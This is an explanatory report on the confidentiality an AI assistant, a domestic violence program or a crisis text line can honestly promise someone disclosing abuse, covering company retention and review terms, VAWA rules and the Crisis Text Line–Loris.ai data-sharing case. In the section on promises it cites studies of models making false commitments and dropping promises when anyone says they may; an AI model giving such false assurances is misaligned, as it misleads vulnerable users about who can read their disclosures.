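# What AI Systems Can and Cannot Promise About Confidentiality in Crisis and Abuse Conversations

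## What confidentiality means and where a chatbot message goes

Confidentiality is the duty to keep a secret that was shared in trust. The philosopher Sissela Bok noted in *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983) that doctors, lawyers and priests have traditionally accepted this duty, and that accountants, bankers and social workers later claimed it too. People now also confide in AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini about violence at home, suicidal thoughts and trouble with the law, often believing that the conversation stays private. What an assistant can truthfully promise them depends mostly on the AI company that runs it and holds its records, and on the laws that company must obey.

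Suppose a woman types to an assistant: "Promise you won't tell anyone. My husband hits me." She is asking for an absolute promise that no one else will learn what she said, under any circumstances. A conditional promise would state its exceptions, as when a counselor explains at the first meeting that the law requires her to report child abuse.

### Privacy, confidentiality, security and privilege

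Privacy is the woman's control over who learns what about her, including her decision whether to type the sentence at all. Confidentiality is the other party's duty once she has told them something. *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, a National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) guide for advocates, makes the same distinction and holds the professional who hears the disclosure responsible for confidentiality.

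Lee (2011), in *Bok on Confidentiality*, divides that duty into a negative part, not disclosing the secret, and a positive part, protecting it. Data security is the technical side of protecting it: the passwords, encryption and access rules that keep outsiders away from a stored message. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of court.

Any of these can hold while another fails. If the husband picks up her unlocked phone and reads the chat, she has lost her privacy, even though the company has disclosed nothing and nobody has broken into its servers. If a contractor reads the chat under terms she accepted, a stranger knows what she wrote even though security has worked as designed. If she had told her sister instead, the sister might keep the secret for years and then have to answer a lawyer's questions about it under oath, because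 US law recognizes no privilege between sisters.

The US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers certain businesses rather than all health information. It binds health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, providers that bill or make similar transactions electronically, and the contractors that handle patient records for them. HIPAA covers what a woman tells her clinic about a bruise, but usually not what she tells a general assistant from her own account, because the technology company that runs it does not treat her, insure her, or work for anyone who does. It can apply if a hospital supplies the assistant to its patients. Some states have passed their own health data laws. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company added a separate policy in January 2026 for users in those states who connect outside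 health apps to Claude, a group that does not include someone who only types a message.

### From the phone to the company's servers

Her message is easiest to read on her own device, where it starts. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* drew on public records and local news and found a dozen instances in two years where chatbot transcripts appeared in the public record of court cases. Many of those transcripts came from the users' devices. A man in Missouri, for example, let an officer search his phone without a warrant. The count is small, but it leaves out every case without a public trace. The woman's husband is a likelier reader than the police. He may know her passcode, and no company's promise can stop him from reading the message on her device.

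The chat also goes into her account history, which anyone who signs in as her can open from another device. Assistants increasingly have a memory, a store of facts they carry from one conversation into later ones. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying help text, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers, and users with the feature can get a summary by typing "What do you know about me?" Her husband could get the same summary if he signed in to her account.

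Other people may legitimately see a user's messages or learn about their chatbot use. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), administrators of a business account may read its content, and OpenAI may tell an employer about an account opened with a work email address. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. These alerts are sensible in most homes but dangerous where the parent is physically abusive.

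A temporary chat avoids some of this because OpenAI keeps it out of the history and creates no memories from it, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The setting helps a good deal against a husband who scrolls through old conversations, but much less against anyone with access to the company's systems.

### What happens on the servers

To answer, the software has to process her words on the company's machines. The Washington Post contrasts this with Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that its operator cannot read them. Some developers now build AI systems that aim for similar privacy, but ordinary consumer assistants do not work that way.

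Automated systems then scan the message. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services for illegal activity and misuse, and it runs systems that look for signs of violence or self-harm. Such a system might flag a woman's message that her husband hits her, even though she has broken no rule. How much privacy she loses after a flag varies. Anthropic keeps chats that its systems flag as usage policy violations for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for those chats for up to seven, according to its article *How long do you store my data?*

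A company's staff or contractors may also read conversations, a practice called human review. OpenAI lists four reasons for it: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models, unless the user opts out of that last use. Google has reviewers read a subset of chats and disconnects those chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. When users allow Anthropic to train on their chats, it unlinks each chat from the user's ID before anyone reads it, according to its article *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

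Such unlinking is a form of de-identification, the removal of names and other details that point to a person. It works well for her opening message, which thousands of women could have written, but less well twenty messages later, when she has mentioned the town, her husband's job at the fire station and the baby's age.

Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, which protects her identity but also means that deleting her activity does not delete those chats. Google can keep them for up to three years.

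Companies may also use her words as training data, the text from which a model learns. All three companies let her opt out, but with exceptions. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy lets Anthropic use a chat for model improvement even after she opts out, if its systems flag the chat for safety review or she reports it. Google's exception is for feedback. If she has switched off the "Keep activity" setting and then sends feedback, even just to say that an answer was kind, Google also receives up to 24 hours of her chats. It keeps reviewed feedback of this kind for up to three years.

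NNEDV warns advocates that private details in training data can resurface in another user's conversation. Its guide gives no specific case, and a single sentence from one chat is unlikely to resurface this way. The better-documented risk is that a record of the chat exists and people can read it.

Copies also outlast the conversation for technical reasons. Google keeps even temporary chats for 72 hours, partly so that they remain available after a system failure. OpenAI and Anthropic can take 30 days to delete a chat from their servers. All three companies may keep chats longer for security or legal reasons. A court can order a company to preserve chats that users have already deleted.

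All three companies also disclose records in response to valid legal demands. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to go to the authorities on their own judgment as well. OpenAI may share personal data to protect the safety of its users or the public, or if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms or the law. Anthropic's July text permits disclosure on a good-faith belief that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to any person, and the woman's message describes such harm. Neither clause requires a court order or her consent. Both companies have therefore kept the right to call the police about a victim, whether or not they would use it.

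The main terms for personal accounts in late 2026 compare as follows.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | September 10, 2026 | Privacy policy July 8, 2026; retention page undated | Notice October 13, 2026; help text October 26, 2026 |
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | As long as "reasonably necessary"; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit on request |
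| After deletion by the user | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Human-reviewed chats remain for up to 3 years |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days; no training | No use for improving Claude | 72 hours; no training |
| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out; de-identified data for up to 5 years | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on |

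Businesses that build on these models get different terms, which matters to a shelter or hotline that wants its own assistant. Some have arranged for the AI company to store nothing. But according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), since June 9, 2026 the company has kept prompts and outputs for its most capable models for 30 days, even for these customers, unless it has told them that they qualify for an exemption. A hotline without an exemption could not truthfully tell callers that an assistant built on one of those models leaves no record.

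### Why a promise of secrecy binds, and whom

Whether anyone owes the woman silence is an ethical question, and Bok's answer has been influential. *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* (Lee, 2011) sets out Bok's four grounds. First, people need control over personal information, partly to protect themselves from danger. Second, sharing secrets is legitimate because human relationships depend on it. Third, a pledge of silence creates an obligation, because whoever makes it gives up some freedom of action. Fourth, professional confidentiality carries extra weight because it is useful to individuals and society.

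The argument from danger applies fully to the woman whether she tells a person or a chatbot, because her husband may hurt her again if he finds out. The argument from relationships fits a commercial chatbot poorly. The professional argument rests on licensing and discipline that AI companies lack, but its underlying reasoning still applies, because she is less likely to describe the violence, and so to get useful advice, if she expects others to find out. The remaining argument is the one based on the pledge.

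Bok never treated these grounds as absolute. In *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?*, she argued that the case for secrecy is much weaker when it shields violence. Her hardest example is a lawyer whose client admits to sexually abusing his small children and wants to sue for custody of them. There the person confiding is the abuser and the victims cannot speak for themselves, whereas the woman writing to the chatbot is a victim speaking for herself. An argument for breaking an abuser's confidence therefore does not straightforwardly justify breaking hers. Anyone who overrides her has to claim to know better than she does what will keep her safe. That claim is incompatible with survivor-centered practice, which leaves decisions about safety, reporting and information to the person who suffered the abuse. If her husband also hits the children, however, Bok's argument applies again.

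In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains why promises bind in terms of assurance. In simplified form, his Principle F applies when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be sure of it. A must also be acting to give B that assurance and have good reason to think it has worked, and both of them must know all this. A must then do the thing unless B agrees otherwise or there is a special justification for not doing it.

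Scanlon's case of the Guilty Secret is meant to show that breaking a promise can wrong someone even if the promise didn't change what they did. *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (Pomona College, 2023) describes a man who asks you to promise not to repeat an embarrassing story about him, and who would have done nothing differently without the promise. He wanted assurance and you gave it, so telling the story still wrongs him. The woman's position is very close to his, because she asked for the promise and disclosed the violence in one message, before any reply could influence her. An assistant that answers "I promise" gives her false assurance about that first disclosure, though it didn't trick her into making it, and probably gives her a reason to say more.

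Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, objects that Scanlon's account wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises, and defends a modified version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival family of theories, in which promisors bind themselves by their own power, whatever the other person comes to expect. The choice between these theories matters more than usual when the speaker is a chatbot. If a promise comes from a special power of the speaker, and a language model lacks that power, then "I promise" on the screen may bind nobody. If the wrong instead lies in false assurance, the question of who gave the woman that assurance has an answer even when the speaker is a machine.

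It is unclear whether a language model can make a promise, because Principle F requires aims and knowledge, and people disagree about whether a model has either. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, consider the related question of whether chatbots can assert things. They find strong considerations on both sides and settle on a middle category, "proto-assertion", which they draw from the way assertion develops in people. The idea could be extended to promises. A small child's "I won't tell" has some features of a promise, but a sensible adult would not rely on it for her safety.

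Two experiments from October 2026 suggest similar caution. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) tested models with 293 requests for some later action. When the models had no tool for the action and the prompt didn't say so, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses and a frontier model failed in 4.4%. Crude false promises may therefore become rare as models improve, but a promise of silence is subtler. In a plain chat the model usually can't tell anybody, so "I won't tell anyone" can be accurate about the model. It can still mislead, because the company's scanners, reviewers and lawyers work from the record without the model's involvement.

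The other experiment concerns who can release a model from a promise. Under Scanlon's principle, only the woman can give permission to share what she said. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that in a simulated workplace chat, larger models dropped their promises when anyone directly told them they could. The scenes were synthetic, and the results may not carry over to a home. But the problem is worse when a husband types into his wife's account, because the software treats his words as hers.

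The company's position is much clearer than the model's. Its staff train the model, can shape what it tells people about privacy, and decide who reads the records. They also know that people confide in it. If they let it assure people of secrecy, they are the ones who lead the woman to rely on that assurance. Scanlon's theory applies even if the company never intended a promise, because alongside Principle F he defends weaker duties to take care not to create false expectations that could seriously harm someone, and to warn people in time. Courts may reason similarly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for the wrong information the chatbot gave about fares. The case was a small claim over a refund, and the decision does not bind American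 courts.

A company that makes no promise can meet the weaker duties with a warning. OpenAI and Google both ask users not to enter sensitive or confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. But these warnings are on help pages and in privacy notices, so the woman may not see them while she is typing in a chat window, perhaps with her husband in the next room.

Any assurance of confidentiality, from a person or a machine, can therefore face three tests:

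1. Control: can the speaker, or the organization behind the speaker, actually bring about the promised silence?
2. Exceptions: does the assurance state the circumstances in which someone else will learn the secret?
3. Understanding: does the listener grasp those exceptions before deciding what to disclose?

A bare "I promise" to the woman fails all three. The companies' published terms do better on exceptions because they list many, but they do little for her understanding if she has never read them.

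## The promise made by domestic violence advocates

Suppose the woman whose husband hits her writes to a local domestic violence program instead of a general chatbot. The person who answers is an advocate, a trained worker who helps victims with safety, housing and the courts. In most such programs, federal law limits what the advocate may tell others. The main rule is a condition on grants under the Violence Against Women Act, or VAWA (34 U.S.C. 12291(b)(2)), and it is much stricter than the AI companies' terms.

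### Whom the rule binds

The rule applies to organizations that receive VAWA money from the Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women, either directly or through another grantee. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions on the VAWA Confidentiality Provision* (2017), the rule covers everything a victim service provider does, even if the grant pays for only a small part of the work.

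Partners that receive none of the money are outside the rule. The office gives the example of a rape crisis center that has a grant and a housing agency that does not. If a victim goes to the crisis center first, the center needs her signed permission to give the agency her details. If she goes to the agency first, the rule lets it pass her details to the center without asking her, though the office advises against this. Victim assistants who work in police departments and prosecutors' offices are outside the rule too, because they also help with the investigation. So a victim can't tell how well the law protects her just from the kind of help she is getting.

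Grants under the Family Violence Prevention and Services Act (FVPSA) carry similar conditions, and so do those under the Victims of Crime Act (VOCA). NNEDV reports that most local domestic violence programs receive both VAWA and FVPSA money, and that more than 30 states have their own confidentiality laws for advocates.

Congress renewed VAWA in 2022. The Victim Rights Law Center's *VAWA, VOCA, and FVPSA Confidentiality Laws* (2022) sets out the renewed text, in which the ban on disclosure and its exceptions match the 2017 guidance. The statute also lists web-based hotlines among victim services, so a message typed to a covered program has the same protection as a phone call.

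### Why encoded data still count

The ban covers any information that could identify a victim or reveal where she is. This includes names, addresses and the internet protocol (IP) address that her phone sends to every website she visits, even when they are encoded, encrypted or hashed.

Hashing turns a name into a string of characters that nobody can directly turn back into the name. But the same name always produces the same string, so anyone who suspects a particular woman used a shelter can hash her name and look for a match. Encryption is stronger, but it protects her only from people who don't have the key.

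People can often be identified without their names. NNEDV gives the example of a 42-year-old white woman with four children aged 11, 9, 8 and 6, whom people in a small community could easily recognize. The same problem arises when an AI company unlinks a chat from the user's account, because the reviewer still reads about the husband at the fire station. A VAWA program would have to treat that chat as identifying information. It could tell a funder that it helped seven people that month, but it could not share her story with the name removed.

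### When a program may disclose

A program may disclose identifying information on three grounds: the victim has signed a release, a statute compels the disclosure, or a court does.

A release is a survivor's informed, written and time-limited permission to share her information. Before she signs, the advocate must discuss with her why somemight need the information, what it would include and who would see it. The release records what they agreed and how long the permission lasts. NNEDV recommends a separate form for each recipient and the shortest period that serves her purpose. That may be a few minutes or hours, though two weeks to a month is common. Her children's father cannot sign for them if he abuses them or her.

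A VAWA program cannot use a blanket release, and it cannot refuse to help a survivor because she won't sign a release. A person who opens an account with an AI assistant must accept monitoring, some human review and disclosure at the company's discretion, with no end date. A VAWA program could not ask for the same consent, because it would be both a blanket release and a condition of service.

When a statute or court requires a program to disclose a survivor's information, the program must make reasonable attempts to notify her and take steps to protect her privacy and safety. NNEDV advises programs to share only the minimum the law requires. It also warns that in most states a subpoena is not a court order, so a lawyer's demand for records often does not entitle a program to release them. The program can ask a judge to reject the demand. The program also has to notify her safely, because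 her husband could learn as much from a letter sent to the house as from the file.

When state law allows but does not require programs to disclose information, for example by calling the police about a clear and present danger, a VAWA-funded program still needs the woman's release or a court order. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms let the companies go to the authorities on their own judgment, and that kind of permission would not be enough under this rule.

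Under this strict rule, some women will refuse help and then suffer serious injuries that a phone call might have prevented. The argument for keeping the rule anyway is that a woman usually knows better than the advocate how her husband will react, and that officers who visit and leave may put her in more danger that evening. The rule has an exception where courts have imposed a duty to warn, because the office treats that duty as a court mandate.

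Even the fact that someone is a client is confidential. If a police officer calls a shelter looking for a survivor, the Office on Violence Against Women tells staff to check that the caller is an officer, explain that they can neither confirm nor deny that she is there, and pass on the message if she is. Abusers often file missing-person reports to find a partner who has left, according to NNEDV, so even a genuine officer may be helping an abuser without knowing it. Staff should give the same answer about everyone, because if they refused to comment only about clients, a refusal would reveal that the person was a client.

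The written release requirement is hard to meet on a hotline, because a caller cannot sign anything over the phone and an oral release does not satisfy the statute. The office suggests that the caller stay on the line while the advocate calls the shelter or landlord. The advocate then discloses nothing, because the caller gives her own details and decides during the call how much to say.

### Reporting child abuse

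If the woman adds that her husband also hits the children, the advocate may no longer be able to keep her secret. Every state has a mandatory reporting law for child abuse. Most of these laws name particular professions, such as teachers, doctors and social workers, but some states, including Texas and New Jersey, require anyone who suspects abuse to report it. If the law requires a program's staff or volunteers to report, VAWA allows it, but the program must still try to notify her. If the law only permits them to report, they need a release or a court order.

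She needs to know this before she mentions the children. In person, an advocate who sees a disclosure coming can politely interrupt and remind her of the duty to report. In a chat, the whole disclosure may arrive before the advocate can reply, as it does when the woman asks for a promise and describes the violence in the same message. NNEDV therefore advises programs to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of every chat, if necessary with a short automatic message. The warning may lead her to say less, and some survivors don't seek help at all because they fear a report.

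It is much less clear whether any reporting law applies to an AI company. In states that list the professions required to report, the people who review chats for a general assistant would usually not be on the list. Where the law covers everyone, its wording seems broad enough to include a reviewer who reads a mother's account of her husband beating a child. But the reviewer may work in another state or country, and may see the chat without a name. Software that flags the chat is not a person who suspects abuse, though a prosecutor might argue that the company is one. The Justice Department's guidance does not address the question, which appears untested in court.

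A separate federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but a written description of a beating is not such material. An assistant therefore shouldn't tell the woman that its company must report what she says about her children, or that the company never would.

### A partner with access to the phone

None of these rules stops her husband from reading her screen. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 means of abuse compiled from earlier research. Many take no technical skill. He can look through her phone, use a PIN he has watched her enter, answer her account recovery questions, or check the phone plan they share. Others involve spyware, including keyloggers, which record what she types. A keylogger captures her message before she sends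 it, so deleting the chat or encrypting it on its way to the server won't hide it from him.

NNEDV's advice on chat services starts with this partner. The advocate first asks whether the woman thinks anyone is monitoring her device, and can suggest a library computer, a phone call or a visit. If she wants to keep chatting anyway, the advocate accepts her decision. The program can set the chat window to close and erase the conversation when it ends. It should also find out how the chat's web address will look in her browser, since her husband may be able to work out what she was doing from the address alone.

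General assistants do nearly the opposite by default, because they save history and use memory. These features are convenient for most people, and a company cannot easily tell which users they endanger.

Her husband may also write to the program and pretend to be her. For continuing conversations, NNEDV recommends a code word that the advocate and the woman change regularly. It advises against relying on a username and password, which are almost the only checks a general assistant uses, because an abusive partner may have guessed them or watched her type them.

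A chat platform also collects data that survivors don't type, such as their IP address, rough location and the times they made contact. Businesses use most of these platforms for customer service, where such records are useful. NNEDV tells programs to collect as little data as they can, delete it quickly, and choose a platform whose employees cannot read the conversations. If a lawyer then subpoenas the platform company, the company has no readable conversations to hand over.

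### What NNEDV tells advocates and technology companies about AI

An advocate who pastes a client's story into a chatbot gives it to the company that runs the chatbot. NNEDV considers this a likely violation of VAWA if the story identifies the client and the tool stores it. NNEDV has found no popular chatbot that meets the confidentiality requirements for survivors' data. It does not object to advocates carefully using AI to summarize a public report or draft a grant proposal that contains no client details.

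In 2017, the Office on Violence Against Women allowed programs to store victims' information on cloud servers if they took reasonable precautions, such as a contract under which the program owns the data. NNEDV is stricter and considers identifying data disclosed if people at an outside technology company can read it. The two positions are compatible if the cloud company holds only encrypted files that it cannot open. They are harder to reconcile for a chatbot, because an ordinary language model has to work on readable text. A contract that ruled out both storage and human review might satisfy the office, but the 2017 guidance predates ChatGPT by five years and does not cover this case.

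NNEDV also suggests how an advocate might ask a client about using translation software. The advocate explains that the text will go to a company's server and that the company claims not to keep it for long, adds "I cannot guarantee complete privacy", and offers to find a human translator instead. This is a good conditional promise because it is short enough to understand under stress and gives the client a real alternative. The guide's advice is weaker where it accepts spoken consent, noted by the advocate, as better than nothing, because the VAWA rule requires written consent if the document identifies the client.

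NNEDV's *Best Practices for Technology Companies Responding to Traumatic Disclosures* describes guidance that NNEDV wrote with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. The guidance covers how companies should receive such disclosures, reply to them and secure the data. It also recommends that companies prioritize the user's consent and safety if they involve the police. No law requires companies to follow it. An AI company that followed it would have to ask the woman before calling anyone about her, which its current terms do not require.

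### Ruth and Aimee

Two chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, already serve survivors specifically. Ruth comes from the Parasol Cooperative, a nonprofit founded by survivors, advocates and technologists. The National Domestic Violence Hotline offers Ruth on its website to people who can't reach a live advocate or aren't ready to talk to one. Aimee comes from the company Aimee Says. KPRC's *AI Companion ‘Aimee Says’ provides advice, support, and comfort* (2024) reported that around 10,000 people used Aimee each month. According to Prakash and colleagues, Ruth uses Anthropic's Claude and Aimee uses OpenAI's GPT models, so both depend on larger AI companies.

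People want such a service. In a five-week pilot, visitors to the Hotline's site started nearly 8,000 chats with Ruth, more than nine times as many as the Hotline had expected. 78% of users found the answers helpful, and one wrote that she had been "too afraid to talk to someone" about her feelings.

However, users may be satisfied with answers that are unsafe. Prakash and colleagues put 193 questions about technology-facilitated abuse to Ruth, Aimee and two general models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.7). They found that 81% of the answers were inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and 60% left out critical safety warnings. The test allowed no follow-up questions, and the general models are now old, so current systems may do better. The missing warnings still matter for confidentiality. If a chatbot tells a woman how to remove spyware without warning her that her husband may notice, following the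 advice could reveal that she has sought help.

The Hotline describes its live services as "confidential" and Ruth as "private". It may not have intended a distinction, but the words differ in substance because "private" does not identify anyone with a duty to keep what the user says secret. The announcement gives no retention period for Ruth's chats and does not name the AI company that provides it. The promise about human advocates is firmer. Under Love Is Respect's *Privacy Policy*, which covers chats with the Hotline, staff purge transcripts "regularly", though that word sets no deadline. They share users' information only with people connected to the Hotline's operations, and they sign a confidentiality policy, so a particular person has accepted the duty in writing.

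Aimee's promises depend on which version a woman uses. Other organizations can add a version called AimeePOP to their websites. Aimee Says' *Embed Aimee on your site* promises that the company neither stores AimeePOP chats nor trains its model on them. Partner organizations receive usage figures and the results of an optional demographic survey. Aimee Says also offers "confidential support" on its home page, alongside chat memory, document upload, journaling and team sharing. Those features require storing what the user wrote, so the no-storage promise cannot cover them.

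Even for AimeePOP, the promise covers only what Aimee Says itself stores, not what OpenAI keeps after its model processes the text. With Ruth, there is the same question about what Anthropic keeps. Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models covers business customers unless they are exempt.

The federal rule would bind Parasol or Aimee Says only if they received a covered grant; serving victims is not enough. Without a grant, each may adopt the rule but does not have to, like the housing agency. Next Step's *Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support*, a local program's advice to survivors, warns that AI chatbots do not fall under the VAWA requirements. That is right about general assistants, but it leaves out the duties of a funded program that puts a chatbot on its own site.

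The Hotline has such duties because it receives FVPSA money, and FVPSA protects identifying information that a program collects in connection with the services people request through it. That arguably covers a chat with Ruth on the Hotline's site. A program probably remains responsible for a service it offers under its own name, though the 2017 guidance does not settle the question. The Hotline could argue that it discloses nothing because the woman gives her details to Parasol's software herself, much as a hotline caller stays on the line and speaks to the shelter. The comparison is weak, because the caller knows she is talking to another organization, whereas Ruth's web address carries the Hotline's name.

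### What a general assistant could adopt now

A covered program could honestly promise the woman that it won't let anyone know she wrote without her written permission, unless a law or a court requires it to. It could tell her that a report about the children might be one such case, and that anyone who can see her phone may see the chat. Her opening message alone would usually give the program no grounds to tell anyone.

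A general assistant cannot truthfully give the same answer, because its company has reserved much wider powers. It could still say something like, "I can't promise that. The company keeps this chat and its staff may read it. Anyone who gets into your phone or account can read it too." She has already disclosed something by then, but she would see the warning before her next message, which may contain her sister's address.

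The assistant could then ask whether her husband ever checks her phone, and explain how to delete the chat or use a temporary one. The company could keep disclosures of abuse out of the assistant's memory unless the user asks it to remember them. When she wants help from someone else, the assistant could find the hotline number or draft a message, and leave her to call or press send. She would still control what the other person learns, which is the main advantage of staying on the line.

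Other changes are up to the company. Its support staff could refuse to tell callers whether someone has an account. It could let users choose a safe contact for notice of legal demands, since a user's husband may read her email. The most valuable change, and probably the hardest to get, would be a commitment not to report what an adult says about violence against herself unless she consents or the law requires it. Companies will want to keep discretion to report in emergencies, although VAWA programs also face emergencies and work without it.

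An ordinary AI assistant cannot currently meet NNEDV's strictest standard, which is that no outside company can read the chat. Meeting it would require building the system differently.

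## Crisis Text Line and the sharing of conversations with Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers answer texts from people in distress, free and at any hour. It describes its support as confidential. It has handled more than 12 million conversations in the United States since 2013, according to Crisis Text Line (2026). Between 2018 and early 2020, it let a for-profit company, Loris.ai, use conversations with names removed to build customer-service software. No texter's identity is known to have leaked, but many people felt that the organization had broken its word.

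### How a text line came to own part of a software company

A text line has to store conversations, because a texter may write again hours later and reach a different volunteer. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), the technology scholar danah boyd, a founding board member, describes the other uses that followed. Supervisors reviewed conversations to coach volunteers, and the organization used old conversations to train new ones. Its software scanned incoming texts so that people in the most physical danger got an answer first. The organization then gave selected academics access to transcripts with names and other direct identifiers removed. Each of these uses drew on one person's words to help someone else, and boyd supported them all.

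In 2016, the organization promised "no commercial use. Never ever ever" on its web page for researchers, in answer to a question about whether it was selling the data. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, traced the page through web archives and reports in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024) that the wording was gone by July 29, 2017. The promise also conflicted with the organization's December 2016 terms, which gave it broad control of the data for any purpose.

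Loris.ai was formed on November 16, 2017, and received a license to use the scrubbed transcripts on January 10, 2018. Nancy Lublin, Crisis Text Line's founder, was chief executive of both organizations.

By boyd's account, the board wanted a steadier income than donations but had turned down groups that wanted to buy the data outright. Volunteers kept saying that their training helped them at work, so Lublin proposed selling something similar to businesses. The board let her start Loris as a separate company, in which Crisis Text Line kept a significant share and the right to a board seat. If Loris did well, dividends or a sale of the shares could pay for crisis counseling. The nonprofit's current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that it made no money from the arrangement.

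The board refused to give Loris full access to Crisis Text Line's systems. Loris got controlled access to scrubbed data, under an agreement modeled on the one for researchers. Loris's product helped customer-service workers judge a customer's mood and choose a reply.

It is unclear how much text Loris used. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes Loris's August 2021 claim that intelligence drawn from "nearly 200 million messages" was at the core of its AI. Trujillo's figures work out to about 30 messages per conversation, so 200 million messages would be around 6.7 million conversations. That is roughly the text line's total in early 2022, two years after Loris last had access. Loris may have been counting everything the text line itself had analyzed, or it may have been exaggerating.

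Crisis Text Line says Loris accessed no data after early 2020. That June, employees raised serious concerns about how the organization was run, and boyd became chair of the board. The board froze the Loris agreement and put off a final decision until 2022.

### From Politico's report to the end of the agreement

Reierson had raised concerns inside the organization, which dismissed him in August 2021, according to *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. He published an open letter that November, but the dispute reached a wide audience only when Politico reported on Loris on January 28, 2022.

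Crisis Text Line first defended itself by arguing that its relationship with Loris.ai had always been public and the data anonymous. It also cited the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had once called it "a model steward of personal data".

On Monday, EPIC (2022) replied that the quotation was out of context. The praise came from a 2018 letter supporting Crisis Text Line's request for access to phone location data in emergencies. EPIC had based the praise on a conversation about sharing data with academics. EPIC had not reviewed the organization's systems, and nobody had mentioned Loris.

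The same day, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the nonprofit asking it to end the arrangement. It did so that evening, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data. Trujillo wrote three years later that it had "required the return or deletion" of the data. Neither account confirms that Loris complied or mentions the models Loris had already trained. Deleting a transcript does not change a model already trained on it. Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include data from e-commerce and other businesses, so the crisis messages may matter less to the product now. The analytics company Contentsquare (2025) completed its purchase of Loris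 in October 2025.

Crisis Text Line handled more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025. In August 2026 it joined a project run by the nonprofit Common Sense Media to write safety standards for AI products that young people use. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) now opens with a short plain-language summary, and texters can ask for deletion by texting DELETE. But the policy still allows the organization to share anonymized data with third parties "for any reason", which would permit another arrangement like the one with Loris. It also states that the organization cannot take back anonymized data it has already shared.

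### How good the defense was

The relationship was public, as claimed, since Loris advertised where it came from, but a texter would have had to follow technology news to learn of it. Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025), several of whom had served on the text line's data ethics committee, write in *Authors' Reply* that even its outside advisers on the ethics of sharing data had not heard of Loris. Those advisers therefore could not have reviewed any proposal to share data with it.

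The organization also pointed to its terms of service (ToS). Every texter received an automatic reply with a link to the terms before the conversation began, and the organization treated continuing as consent. This is the weakest part of the defense, and boyd rejected it, saying "A ToS is not consent." From the start, boyd had assumed that nobody in crisis would read the terms.

The hope of revenue deserves more sympathy. Crisis counseling is expensive, and boyd complains that large technology companies sent people to the text line while paying little or nothing toward the cost. But boyd voted yes for a different reason, hoping that if Loris taught more people to handle painful conversations, fewer would need a crisis line. That hope was reasonable when the company trained people, but it was a much weaker reason to build software for customer complaints. Looking back, boyd would have voted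 no.

That leaves the claim that scrubbing had made the data anonymous.

### How a scrubbed conversation can identify someone

Suppose a woman sends several texts, and the service replaces her name and her town before sharing them. This invented example runs her messages together:

> I'm NAME. I teach music at both schools in TOWN. My husband was driving the bus that went off the bridge in March. Everyone is kind to him but nobody asks about me. Some nights I don't want to wake up.

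Any of her colleagues would recognize her and learn that she has had suicidal thoughts. A stranger could identify her in a few minutes. Searching for a school bus that went off a bridge in March would probably turn up a local news story naming the driver, and the schools' staff pages might then list a music teacher with the same surname. There are thousands of music teachers, and a bus crash involves many families, but only one woman fits both descriptions.

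The service could remove more identifying detail by changing the crash to "an accident" and the two schools to "work". This would make her much safer, but a volunteer learning from the conversation would no longer see why she feels invisible. Under the federal rule for domestic violence programs, even the version without names would count as identifying information.

In *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists compared case histories with de-identified versions to test how recognizable a case remains to someone who knows it. A language model had rewritten one history without explicit identifiers, but a psychiatrist still found that "the course and symptom pattern are described in a very similar way". All five psychiatrists who assessed that case thought the rewrite was riskier than a version produced by a method designed to alter the story itself.

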